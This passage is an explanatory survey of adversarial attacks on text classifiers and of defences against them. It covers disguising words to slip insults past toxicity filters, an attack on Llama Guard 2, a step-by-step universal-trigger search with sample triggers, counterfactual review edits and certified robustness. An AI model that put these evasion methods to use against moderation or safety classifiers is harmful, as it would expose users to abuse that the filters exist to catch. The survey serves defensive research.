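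Their program disguises every lexicon word in a comment, choosing one of three methods at random. It can scramble the inner letters, replace some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, or substitute a similarly spelled word from a dictionary. To add distractors, the program splits the comment at a random point, finds the longest run of words outside the lexicon that starts in each part, and repeats those runs at the end. These distractors come from the comment itself, unlike the friendly words that Gröndahl and colleagues had added.

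The table shows recall, the share of toxic comments a classifier catches, on the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's 2018 competition. ELMo is an older language model that reads words letter by letter. The last column shows recall for classifiers trained on comments with the same kinds of disguises and distractors.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
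| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.632 |
| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | 0.643 |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 | 0.696 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Denoising model | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.733 |
| BERT and denoising model together | – | 0.725 | 0.799 |

BERT lost 31 points of recall and recovered 16 of them through training. The attack hid about 34% of the comments that BERT had caught, compared with ToxicTrap's 99% against DistilBERT. The two experiments used different classifiers and data, but the gap gives some idea of how much access to scores helps an attacker. Even without queries, hiding a third of the insults a classifier would otherwise catch is a serious problem for a large site.

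The disguises caused nearly all of the drop in BERT's recall. On their own they lowered it to 0.608, while distractors alone lowered it only to 0.882. Kurita and colleagues explain that a disguise removes the sign of toxicity, whereas a distractor only dilutes it. The lexicon missed some obvious swear words, so a more careful attacker could probably lower recall further.

Ten people rated the toxicity of 200 comments, half of them toxic, and nobody saw both the original and the altered version of the same comment. The original seemed more toxic than the altered version in 14% of cases, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 1% level. This is reassuring, but the nontoxic half had no toxicity to lose. If all 28 of these cases were toxic comments, then 28% of the toxic comments seemed milder after the attack, though some of that would be ordinary disagreement between raters.

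The denoising model in the table is the researchers' own defence. Like Pruthi and colleagues' network, it predicts the intended word from the letters as written and the rest of the sentence. Context matters because "duck" is an ordinary word in a sentence about ponds and a likely disguise elsewhere. The model requires rough information about how attackers alter letters, but not about which words they will alter. It handled disguised words better than BERT, but BERT caught more of the comments with distractors, so averaging their scores worked better than using either one.

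Noisy training lowered BERT's recall on clean comments only slightly, from 0.914 to 0.904. But F1 fell from 0.685 to 0.653, which means the share of flagged comments that were toxic fell from about 55% to 51%. Because toxic comments are rare, nearly half of the comments BERT flagged were harmless even before this training.

### Switching off one attention head

Bespalov, Kurita and their colleagues defended classifiers by changing the training data or adding another model. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of the classifier itself that attacks exploit.

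BERT and RoBERTa represent each word as a vector and update it in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which bring in information from other words. For word i, a head computes a weight a_ij for every word j in the text and outputs

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

where v_j is the head's own version of word j's vector. If a head gives "idiot" a high weight when it updates "you", the new vector for "you" carries information about the insult. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the word's existing vector.

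The researchers switched off each of the 144 heads in turn by replacing its output with zeros, and measured the change in the classifier's loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the predicted probability of "toxic". If the loss on ordinary texts rises without a head, the head is crucial to correct labels. If the loss on attacked texts falls without it, the head is "vulnerable", because it was helping the attack.

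The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on two datasets, the Jigsaw comments and ToxiGen. ToxiGen contains GPT-3-generated statements about 13 minority groups, many of them hostile without using rude words. Their white-box attack shifts the word vectors in the direction that raises the loss, within a fixed limit, then swaps in real words close to the shifted vectors. For example, it changed "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" to "your terms are consistent with those of most imbeciles", and the label became "non-toxic".

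On Jigsaw, one head in each model mattered most both for classifying ordinary comments and for the attacks' success. When the researchers switched off head 1 in RoBERTa's layer 6, accuracy on a balanced set of ordinary comments fell from 79.9% to 68.3%, but accuracy on attacked comments rose by 70.4 points from almost zero. Switching off BERT's main head, in layer 9, raised accuracy on attacked comments by 50.5 points. The same two heads also mattered most on attacked ToxiGen texts, although switching them off raised accuracy by only about 24 points.

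The classifiers' accuracy starts near zero because Furniturewala and Zubiaga kept only the texts on which the attack had succeeded. Against RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the attack succeeded on 32.6% of the comments, which would leave RoBERTa's after-attack accuracy at around 62% across the whole test set.

They then compared switching off the top two heads with two kinds of retraining, FGM and data augmentation. FGM, a form of adversarial training, shifts the word vectors slightly in the most damaging direction. Data augmentation adds attacked texts to the training data, one for every three ordinary texts.

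| Accuracy: ordinary / attacked texts | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.5% / 0.0% | 82.3% / 0.2% | 86.2% / 0.0% |
| Two heads off | 94.7% / 66.0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 85.5% / 29.8% |
| FGM | 95.0% / 42.7% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 86.9% / 38.7% |
| Data augmentation | 88.7% / 65.8% | 83.6% / 59.1% | 82.9% / 45.3% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

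On Jigsaw, switching off the heads worked best and lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by at most 0.6 points. Augmentation left RoBERTa at 83.6% accuracy, worse than a program that always answers "non-toxic". On ToxiGen the order reversed, and augmentation worked best without any loss on ordinary texts. The researchers think that Jigsaw classifiers rely mostly on one head, which is easy to exploit and easy to switch off, while ToxiGen classifiers rely on many.

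### Which comments the defence rescued

The Jigsaw comments used for the attack included 583 toxic ones and 6,817 harmless ones, and the researchers attacked both kinds. Because only 583 were toxic, at least three-quarters of the 2,415 successful attacks on RoBERTa must have made harmless comments look toxic. For BERT, the share was at least 88%. Most of the recovery could therefore come from harmless comments.

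The researchers' own figures make it possible to check. They repeated the test of switching off two heads with different shares of toxic texts, from 10% to 90%. If the defence changes accuracy by t points on toxic texts and h points on harmless ones, then with a toxic share of r the overall change should be

change = r · t + (1 − r) · h

RoBERTa's recovery on attacked Jigsaw comments was 87.1 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and 9.9 points when 90% were. Solving the two equations gives t ≈ 0 and h ≈ 97, which closely fit the figures for the shares in between. The table gives t and h for all four classifiers, in percentage points.

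| Classifier | Ordinary toxic texts | Ordinary harmless texts | Attacked toxic texts | Attacked harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | −21 | +1 | 0 | +74 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | −41 | +3 | 0 | +97 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | −2 | +1 | +13 | +34 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +1 | −3 | +40 | +26 |

On Jigsaw, the defence corrected the classification of harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but of essentially none of the toxic comments that the attack had made look harmless. It also made RoBERTa miss about 41 more of every 100 unaltered toxic comments. Judging from its accuracy on the balanced and unbalanced test sets, RoBERTa detected roughly 63% of them before, so it would detect just over 20% with the two heads off. Accuracy on the unbalanced test set fell by only 0.6 points because toxic comments made up 7.9% of it.

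This fits the researchers' explanation that the Jigsaw heads specialise in detecting toxicity. An attack on a harmless comment activates these heads, so disconnecting them prevents the false positive. But it also prevents most correct detections of toxic comments, which makes it a poor defence for a site that wants to catch insults.

It also changes how to interpret the reversal on ToxiGen. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, RoBERTa recovered 48.6 points on Jigsaw and 32.7 on ToxiGen, a much smaller gap than in the headline figures. On toxic texts alone, switching off the heads helped only on ToxiGen. The researchers don't split the results for FGM and augmentation in the same way, so it isn't clear which defence would catch the largest number of disguised insults.

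They also tried the method on Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. Switching off one head raised accuracy on attacked ToxiGen texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. The abstract appears to apply the 0.6-point limit on lost accuracy to this result too, but according to the limitations section, nobody has yet measured how this affects accuracy on ordinary texts.

### Differences between demographic groups

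Furniturewala and Zubiaga also broke down the results by the demographic group mentioned in each text, with 20 groups in Jigsaw and 13 in ToxiGen. Switching off two of BERT's heads recovered 67.1 points on the attacked Jigsaw comments overall. It recovered 49.7 points for comments mentioning Black people, 57.5 for white people, 81.8 for Buddhists, 90.0 for Hindus and 100 for people with intellectual disabilities. On ToxiGen, the recovery for texts about Native Americans was 40.6 points with BERT and 43.2 with RoBERTa. The smallest recovery for any group was 9.8 points, for texts about Chinese people.

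The researchers warn that several of the extreme Jigsaw figures come from groups with fewer than 30 attacked comments. The three highest recoveries are among them. The ToxiGen results are based on about 700 attacked texts per classifier, or about 50 per group, so ten-point gaps between groups could easily be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that some groups are more vulnerable to attack than others, but their figures measure how well a defence works on attacks that have already succeeded. A group could have low recovery and still be hard to attack. The mix of toxic and harmless comments could also produce much of the variation on Jigsaw, because the defence rescues only harmless ones. If the attacked comments about Black people were more often toxic than those about Buddhists, recovery would be lower for Black people even if BERT treated both groups the same way.

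*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), a study of image classifiers, offers a more direct measure. It defines robustness bias as a difference between groups in their examples' average distance from the boundary where the label changes. A classifier can be 100% accurate for two groups and still have this bias if one group's examples lie closer to the boundary and need less alteration to cross it. For toxicity classifiers, one could compare each group's attack success rate, or the number of words an attack has to change, separately for toxic and harmless comments because the harms differ. Attacks that hide insults aimed at a group expose its members to them, while small changes that make harmless comments about a group look toxic cause the filter to silence people who mention it.

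### Could an attacker work around the missing head?

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked the classifier with all its attention heads working, then switched some off and checked how many of the attacked texts it now labelled correctly. They didn't attack the altered classifier again. They chose which heads to switch off using one half of the attacked texts and tested the choice on the other half, and the results differed by less than a point. This shows that the choice didn't depend on particular examples, but both halves came from the same attack on the same unaltered classifier.

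An attacker with the parameters could switch off the same heads and compute new gradients through the other 142. The resulting shifts in the word vectors would favour changes that work on the remaining heads. A score-based attacker wouldn't need to know which heads were off, because a search that queries the altered classifier adapts automatically. Pruthi and colleagues' experience with retraining suggests that a fresh search could undo much of the gain, though it's hard to say how much without trying it.

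Making a harmless comment look toxic might remain difficult, since the head that most easily triggers a toxic label would be gone. Hiding an insult on Jigsaw would probably become easier, because the altered classifier misses far more insults and many commenters could post theirs unchanged.

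## Trigger phrases and edited reviews in SST and IMDB

Most attacks rewrite each text separately and try to keep its meaning. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a single phrase that would mislead a sentiment classifier when added to almost any sentence. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit film reviews so that the opinion reversed, then checked whether the classifier's label changed too. Both experiments give some idea of what a classifier has learned in general from its training data.

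### One phrase for every sentence

Wallace and colleagues call such a phrase a universal trigger. Finding one takes white-box access to a classifier, but afterwards anybody can paste it in front of a review without sending a single query. The search looks for the trigger t that minimises

the average of L(ỹ, F(t; x)) over many sentences x

where ỹ is the label the attacker wants, (t; x) is the sentence with the trigger in front, and the loss L shrinks as the classifier moves towards ỹ. The method adapts HotFlip, the character-swapping attack that Gil and colleagues had imitated.

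1. Start with "the the the" and put it in front of a batch of sentences, all positive or all negative.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each trigger word's vector, averaged over the batch.
3. For the first position, score every word in the vocabulary by (e′ − e) · ∇L, where e is the current word's vector and e′ the candidate's.
4. Try the 20 words with the lowest scores on the batch and keep the one that gives the lowest actual loss.
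5. Do the same for the other positions, then repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

Suppose word vectors had only two numbers, with e = (1, 0) and a gradient of (0.5, −1). A candidate at (0, 1) would score −1.5 and one at (2, 1) would score −0.5, so the first should lower the loss more. The score is only a straight-line estimate, so step 4 checks the best candidates.

The researchers excluded words in a sentiment lexicon from the triggers, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative sentence would not be a fair test of the classifier. They searched for triggers on SST's development set and measured the results on its test set. The first classifier in the table is an LSTM that takes words as input. The second uses ELMo, which takes characters as input, so its triggers are strings of four characters.

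| Classifier | Direction | Trigger | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Positive to negative | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% → 29.1% |
| LSTM | Negative to positive | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% → 23.6% |
| ELMo | Positive to negative | u^{b | 89.1% → 51.5% |
| ELMo | Negative to positive | m&s~ | 90.1% → 52.2% |

For the LSTM, these are attack success rates of about 66% and 73%. TextFooler did better against an LSTM on similar sentences, but it tailored its changes to each sentence and needed over 100 queries each time. Longer triggers work better. In the positive-to-negative direction, a one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46% and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

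### Does the phrase change the opinion?

Wallace and colleagues don't report asking readers whether the triggers change a review's sentiment. "Zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no opinion, so a sentence that goes on to call a film "thoroughly delightful" is still praise. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" at most suggests a genre. These triggers probably almost never change the correct label, although any reader would notice that something is wrong with the text.

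In other tasks, trigger phrases are less certain to preserve the text's meaning. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) applies them to fact-checking, where a classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody", which may well change what the claim says. Triggers chosen to also preserve the claim's meaning misled the classifier less often.

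Attackers want triggers that don't look like gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) presents triggers that seem natural to human readers, and Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, filter candidates by part of speech and penalise phrases that a language model finds improbable. They report that accuracy on SST fell as low as 4% for positive sentences and 12% for negative ones. These results are stronger than those from 2019, but a phrase that makes sense is also more likely to express an opinion, even if none of its words is on a list of sentiment words. Human checks therefore matter more for these triggers than for nonsense such as "zoning tapping fiennes". Adversarial training with the new triggers raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%, which is no better than guessing between two labels.

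### Reviews edited to mean the opposite

Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 IMDB reviews, leaving out the longest fifth of the dataset, and showed each review to two workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every result, rejected about 2%, and kept 2,440 pairs of original and edited reviews, 488 of them for testing.

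Some workers only replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars". A more inventive worker turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" and added "who are they kidding?". When two workers edited the same review, they mostly changed different places. On average, both had changed only 25.5% of the positions that either had changed, so there are usually several ways to reverse a review's sentiment.

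The table shows accuracy on original and edited test reviews. The SVM, or support vector machine, is a simple classifier that gives every word a weight and ignores word order.

| Training reviews | SVM: original / edited | LSTM: original / edited | BERT: original / edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
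| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% / 60.9% | 86.3% / 68.0% | 93.2% / 88.3% |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 edited | 87.8% / 76.2% | 88.7% / 79.5% | 93.2% / 93.9% |

The SVM trained on 1,700 original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited reviews, and the one trained on edited reviews did badly on the originals. Training on both kinds fixed most of the problem. BERT trained on both scored 1.7 percentage points lower on the originals than BERT trained on 3,400 originals, a difference of about eight reviews out of 488.

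The SVM's word weights help explain this. "Romantic", "lives" and "both" counted towards a positive label, and "horror", "minutes" and "script" towards a negative one. Suppose 60 of the 100 reviews that mention "horror" are negative. The workers reverse all 100 opinions but leave "horror" alone, so 60 of the edited versions are positive. The word is then weak evidence of a negative opinion in the originals and of a positive one in the edited reviews. In the combined data it appears in 100 reviews with each label, so the word alone doesn't help the classifier predict the label.

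This also makes the edited reviews an unusually harsh test. Irrelevant words in them point to the wrong label nearly every time they pointed to the right one before, whereas in restaurant reviews they might only become useless. Treating "horror" as slight evidence of a bad review is reasonable on ordinary IMDB reviews, so the 51% understates what a classifier that does this has learned.

### The same reviews, edited by researchers

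For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had researchers rather than crowd workers edit the same 488 test reviews. A contrast set is a small group of texts that closely resemble a test item but usually have a different correct label. The editors did not see a classifier's predictions, so that the set would not just collect one model's mistakes. In one review, "extremely tolerant" became "extremely amused" and "quite sick" became "quite happy".

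BERT labelled 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly. When the researchers tested themselves on at least 100 pairs that they had not edited, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so the edited reviews were not harder for people. The best BERT that Kaushik and colleagues trained without edited reviews scored 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits, which suggests that the researchers' edits were slightly harder.

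Gardner and colleagues also report a consistency of 77.8%, meaning that BERT labelled both versions correctly in that share of pairs. Since it labelled 93.8% of the originals correctly, it got the original right and the edited version wrong in about 16% of pairs. There are only two labels, so it gave both versions of these reviews the same one. This happened for about one in six of the originals it had labelled correctly.

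A contrast set can expose a classifier's errors on texts similar to the originals, but a classifier with a perfect score may still misclassify similar texts that the set doesn't include.

### Two opposite errors

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call the two kinds of mistake "fickle" and "obstinate". In the table, F is the classifier's label and y is the true label, as before.

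| | Fickle, or over-sensitive | Obstinate, or under-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| What the edit does | Leaves the true label as it was | Changes the true label |
| What the classifier does | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
| Formally | F(x′) ≠ F(x), y(x′) = y(x) | F(x′) = F(x), y(x′) ≠ y(x) |
| How researchers look for it | Misspellings, synonym swaps, triggers | Edited reviews, contrast sets, antonym swaps |
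| Example result | LSTM on positive SST sentences, 86.2% → 29.1% | BERT on the IMDB contrast set, 93.8% → 84.2% |

Defences against synonym swaps can make a classifier less likely to change its answer, even when an edit changes a review's sentiment. In the extreme case, which real defences don't reach, a classifier that always gave the same answer would be immune to synonym swaps but would fail every contrast set, because contrast sets include edits that change the correct label.

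The problem arises when a defence treats words with nearby vectors as similar in meaning. Suppose that "terrible" is 0.30 away from "horrific" and 0.25 away from "wonderful" (invented numbers). A defence that trains the classifier to keep its label for every replacement within 0.30 teaches it to ignore a change from "terrible" to "wonderful" as well as one to "horrific". The larger the distance allowed, the more real reversals of opinion the classifier learns to ignore. Adversarial training can have the same effect when it uses rewrites that reversed the opinion, such as BAE's "still manages".

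Chen and colleagues tested SAFER, a training method that repeatedly swaps words at random for near neighbours among the word vectors. They used MNLI, a task in which the classifier judges how two sentences are related. With SAFER, the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT fell from 37% to 11%, but the rate for antonym attacks, which succeed when the classifier wrongly keeps its answer, rose from 57% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%.

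The trade-off isn't a law, though. With A2T, the faster adversarial training method from 2021, antonym attacks on MNLI stayed within about a point of where they had been. On a dataset of paired questions, A2T made BERT less obstinate and RoBERTa slightly more so. Chen and colleagues' own method trains on both kinds of edit, adding the penalty

max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

where d is the distance between the classifier's internal vectors for two texts, x_f is a version with synonyms, x_o is a version with an antonym, and m is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. On MNLI this lowered BERT's antonym failures to 34% and its synonym failures to 26%. Both are better than with ordinary training, but SAFER is still well ahead on synonyms.

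None of these experiments used sentiment data. Chen and colleagues chose sentence pairs because a single antonym usually changes the relation between two sentences, whereas a long review can keep its overall sentiment despite one. They also tried the Wikipedia toxicity comments, but adding toxic words already succeeded almost every time, so they could not observe a trade-off.

### How much do the training data explain?

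One popular explanation is that if a handful of words predicts the label well enough, a classifier can score well on a benchmark without learning how those words work in a sentence. An attacker then only has to change or add a few of them.

The best evidence for this comes from SNLI, an older benchmark of sentence pairs. Wallace and colleagues put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence in pairs where it follows from the first. Accuracy on those pairs fell from about 90% to 0.5% or less for three classifiers, including one that had played no part in the search. They then ranked all the words in the benchmark by

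PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for "contradiction". Adding high-ranking words without any gradient search also worked, and "tv" alone lowered one classifier's accuracy on these pairs to 1.45%. "Nobody" might change the meaning of a sentence, but "tv" hardly could.

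They did not do this analysis for SST. The SST triggers could have a similar origin, since "comedy" may have been more common in good reviews, and a name that occurs in only one review occurs with only one label. But "u^{b" can't be a cue from film reviews, since practically nobody writes it. It seems more likely that ELMo responds unpredictably to strings unlike anything in its training data. Dataset cues also don't fully explain the triggers for a question-answering benchmark, where phrases made from high-PMI words were only slightly better than adding the attacker's preferred answer by itself, and the searched triggers did much better.

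Kaushik and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. They deleted the passages that the workers had changed, trained classifiers on the remaining text, and tested them on whole reviews. The SVM scored 57.8% and the LSTM 60.2%, so the remaining text predicts the label only weakly. BERT scored 49.2%. When BERT was trained on 1,700 complete original reviews, it classified 82.2% of the edited reviews correctly, which would be impossible if it depended mainly on words like "horror". Gardner and colleagues concluded that models already handled IMDB fairly well compared with most of the ten benchmarks they tested. Scores on some of those benchmarks fell by 15 to 25 points.

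A second kind of shortcut, counting opinion words and ignoring their context, is harder to rule out. The words that the crowd workers inserted most often included "bad", "great", "good" and "best", so a classifier that used this shortcut could still get most of the edited reviews right, although it would miss "is supposed to be fantastic". High accuracy on these reviews is therefore good evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on irrelevant words, but much weaker evidence that it accounts for how opinion words combine. Finished TextFooler rewrites also transfer poorly between classifiers trained on the same reviews, which suggests that the data are not the whole cause.

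*Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious, since context can always reverse it. It also reports that larger datasets are more likely to show such correlations, as ordinary statistics would predict. If 52% of a word's occurrences are in positive reviews, the excess over half is indistinguishable from chance in 100 occurrences but far beyond chance in 10,000. The claim that all these correlations are spurious seems too strong for sentiment, because "terrible" is evidence of a complaint, and a reader who saw only that word would also use it.

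A correlation also doesn't prove that a classifier relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for correlations and tests reliance in separate steps. A language model reads batches of unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter, each with a short expression that a computer can check on any text. A second model then makes counterfactual edits to test whether the classifier's answer depends on the pattern.

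### Are edited reviews better training data?

Gains on edited test reviews come partly from familiarity with the workers' editing. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits contained traces that a classifier trained on them could learn to use. Text from other sources is a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on either 3,400 original reviews or 1,700 pairs, each an original and its edited version, and tested them on three outside sources. Training on pairs gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews, even though the pairs included only half as many different originals.

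The benefit did not carry over to SNLI. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited pairs helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made classifiers less robust to difficult examples. Minimal edits may also be too small. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites of reviews with larger changes, and in some settings these were better training data than the human edits.

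Automatic edits can have the opposite label problem, because they are meant to change a review's opinion but can leave it the same. *SALAD* (2025) gives the example of a review that begins "Long, boring, blasphemous". A human editor changed this to "Long, fascinating, soulful". A program called CORE instead produced a sentence that is still negative, in which the writer hates the film and is tired of watching it.

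### Newer models

Researchers do not seem to have published results for the latest language models on either set of edited IMDB reviews. The closest recent test, *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), used synthetic edits to reverse the sentiment of texts from low-resource, culturally specific settings. Its score is F1 multiplied by coverage, so unanswered texts lower it. GPT-4-Turbo rose from 0.960 to 0.980 after the edits, while the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B fell from 0.783 to 0.349. Part of that fall came from incomplete output, so it overstates how often the smaller model missed the reversal.

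Even GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, and a new test on IMDB would be hard to interpret. Both edited sets have been public for about six years, so a model trained on the reviews and their labels could score well from memory. Fresh edits of recent reviews would avoid this, but each review would take five to ten minutes of work.

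## Guaranteed accuracy under synonym swaps on IMDB

Researchers have judged most of these defences by attacking them. But when TextFooler fails to change a review's label, we learn only that the rewrites it tried don't work. A review with only ten replaceable words can have millions of versions, and an attack usually tests a few hundred or a few thousand. Under the synonym rules in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the median IMDB review has 10^31 permitted versions. Nobody can test them all, and a better search may find one that changes the label after an earlier search missed it.

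A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the correct label to every permitted version of a text. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which a program can produce this proof. It gives a lower limit on how well the classifier would do against a perfect attacker, while an actual attack gives an upper limit:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy against a perfect attacker ≤ after-attack accuracy

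The upper limit on accuracy can be too high because the attack may miss a synonym swap that causes an error, and the lower limit can be too low because the proof may fail for a text even when no swap would cause one.

### Adding up the worst case

The proof is easy for a classifier that adds up one weight per word and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Take the review "a charming film with clever jokes" (the review, the weights and the synonyms are invented, and "a" and "with" count for nothing):

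| Word | Weight | Permitted synonyms | Lowest weight in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 2.0 | delightful 2.4, cute 1.2 | 1.2 |
| film | 0.1 | picture 0.0, movie −0.2 | −0.2 |
| clever | 1.5 | smart 1.1, crafty −0.3 | −0.3 |
| jokes | 0.2 | quips 0.3, gags −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 3.8 | | 0.3 |

No version can score below 0.3, so all 81 versions get the label "positive". The program only had to check 12 weights to prove this. If "gags" had a weight of −0.8, the lowest score would be −0.1, and the same calculation would have found that "a cute movie with crafty gags" was a successful attack.

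### Carrying ranges through a neural network

A neural network combines words in more complicated ways, so adding up the lowest weights doesn't work. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, computes a range for every number inside the network. Researchers had used it on image classifiers, and Jia and colleagues adapted it to text.

1. For each word, collect its vector and those of its synonyms, and record the lowest and highest value at each position.
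2. When a layer computes a weighted sum, find the highest possible result by using the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for those with negative weights. Do the reverse for the lowest result.
3. When a layer applies a function that never decreases, apply it to both ends of the range.
4. Check whether the range of the final score lies entirely on the correct side of the threshold.

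For example, if a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 3, then 2a − b is between −1 and 4.

The true value always lies inside the range, but the range is often wider than necessary. Suppose a word has the vector (0, 1) and its only synonym has (1, 0). The ranges also allow (1, 1), which belongs to neither word. IBP also doesn't account for how numbers depend on each other. If h is between 0 and 1, then h − h is always 0, but subtracting the two ranges gives a range from −1 to 1.

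Each layer widens ranges that are already too wide. If the width doubled at every layer, it would grow 4,096-fold over 12 layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with depth. It gives no certified accuracy for IBP on BERT because the ranges become too loose to use.

### Training for the certificate

Jia and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by making them part of the training. Their classifiers minimise

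(1 − κ) · L + κ · L_max

where L is the ordinary loss and L_max is the top of the range for the loss over all permitted versions. For IMDB, κ rises to 0.8 while the ranges grow from zero to full width. The classifier also learns to rearrange the word vectors before the program computes their ranges, so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. Without this step, the researchers could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

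They compared certified training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each review. They left out adversarial training because running an attack at every training step would have been too slow. The attack was a version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search. Each table cell gives accuracy under attack, followed by certified accuracy.

| Training | Averaged word vectors | Convolutional network | LSTM |
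|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.6% / 0.8% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 6.9% / 0.0% |
| Augmented | 34.6% / 3.5% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 33.0% / 0.0% |
| Certified | 70.5% / 68.9% | 75.0% / 74.2% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

Against a perfect attacker limited to these swaps, the convolutional network with certified training would label between 74.2% and 75.0% of the reviews correctly. The network trained with data augmentation would label between 0.3% and 35.2% correctly. Nothing in its training kept the ranges used for certification narrow, so its low certified accuracy doesn't show that it is fragile. The LSTM did worst, perhaps because it reads a review word by word and the excess width in these ranges builds up.

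Certified training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it larger didn't help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. But checking certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

The remaining errors were mostly on reviews that were already difficult for the classifier. Before the attack, it was more than 70% confident in the correct label in only 14% of the cases where the attack succeeded, compared with 92% for the normally trained network.

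### Taking a vote over random swaps

If a classifier gave all synonyms the same vector, no swap would change its output and it would not need the ranges. However, this would also merge words with opposite meanings, because near-synonyms form chains. Jia and colleagues found that joining every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group. That group would include "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a sentiment classifier needs to tell apart.

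Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, use a softer version of this idea, called randomised smoothing. Each word gets a set of up to 100 nearby words from its chain. The program makes many copies of a review, replaces each word at random with one from its set, and lets the classifier vote on the copies. Synonyms have overlapping sets, so swapping one for another changes only some of the possible copies. Let q_i be the smallest overlap between word i's set and the set of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set. Then no combination of swaps can change a label's share of the vote by more than

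Q = 1 − q_1 · q_2 · … · q_n

An attack could shift up to Q of the vote from the winning label to the other one, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2Q. With ten replaceable words and an overlap of 0.98 for each, Q is about 0.18 and the lead must exceed about 0.37. A vote of 70% to 30% would be certified, but 65% to 35% would not. The program estimates the vote from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence (99%, say).

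SAFER needs only the classifier's outputs, so the classifier's depth doesn't matter. On IMDB, it reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT and 81.16% with a convolutional network, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method on the same synonym list. Jia and colleagues' original paper reported 74.2%, and the difference may be due to Ye and colleagues' different rule for choosing synonyms. The 2022 paper on causal intervention reports 76.45% on IMDB as the best result among the methods it compared, but this is well below SAFER's own figure. Certified accuracies from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which method is better unless the synonym lists match.

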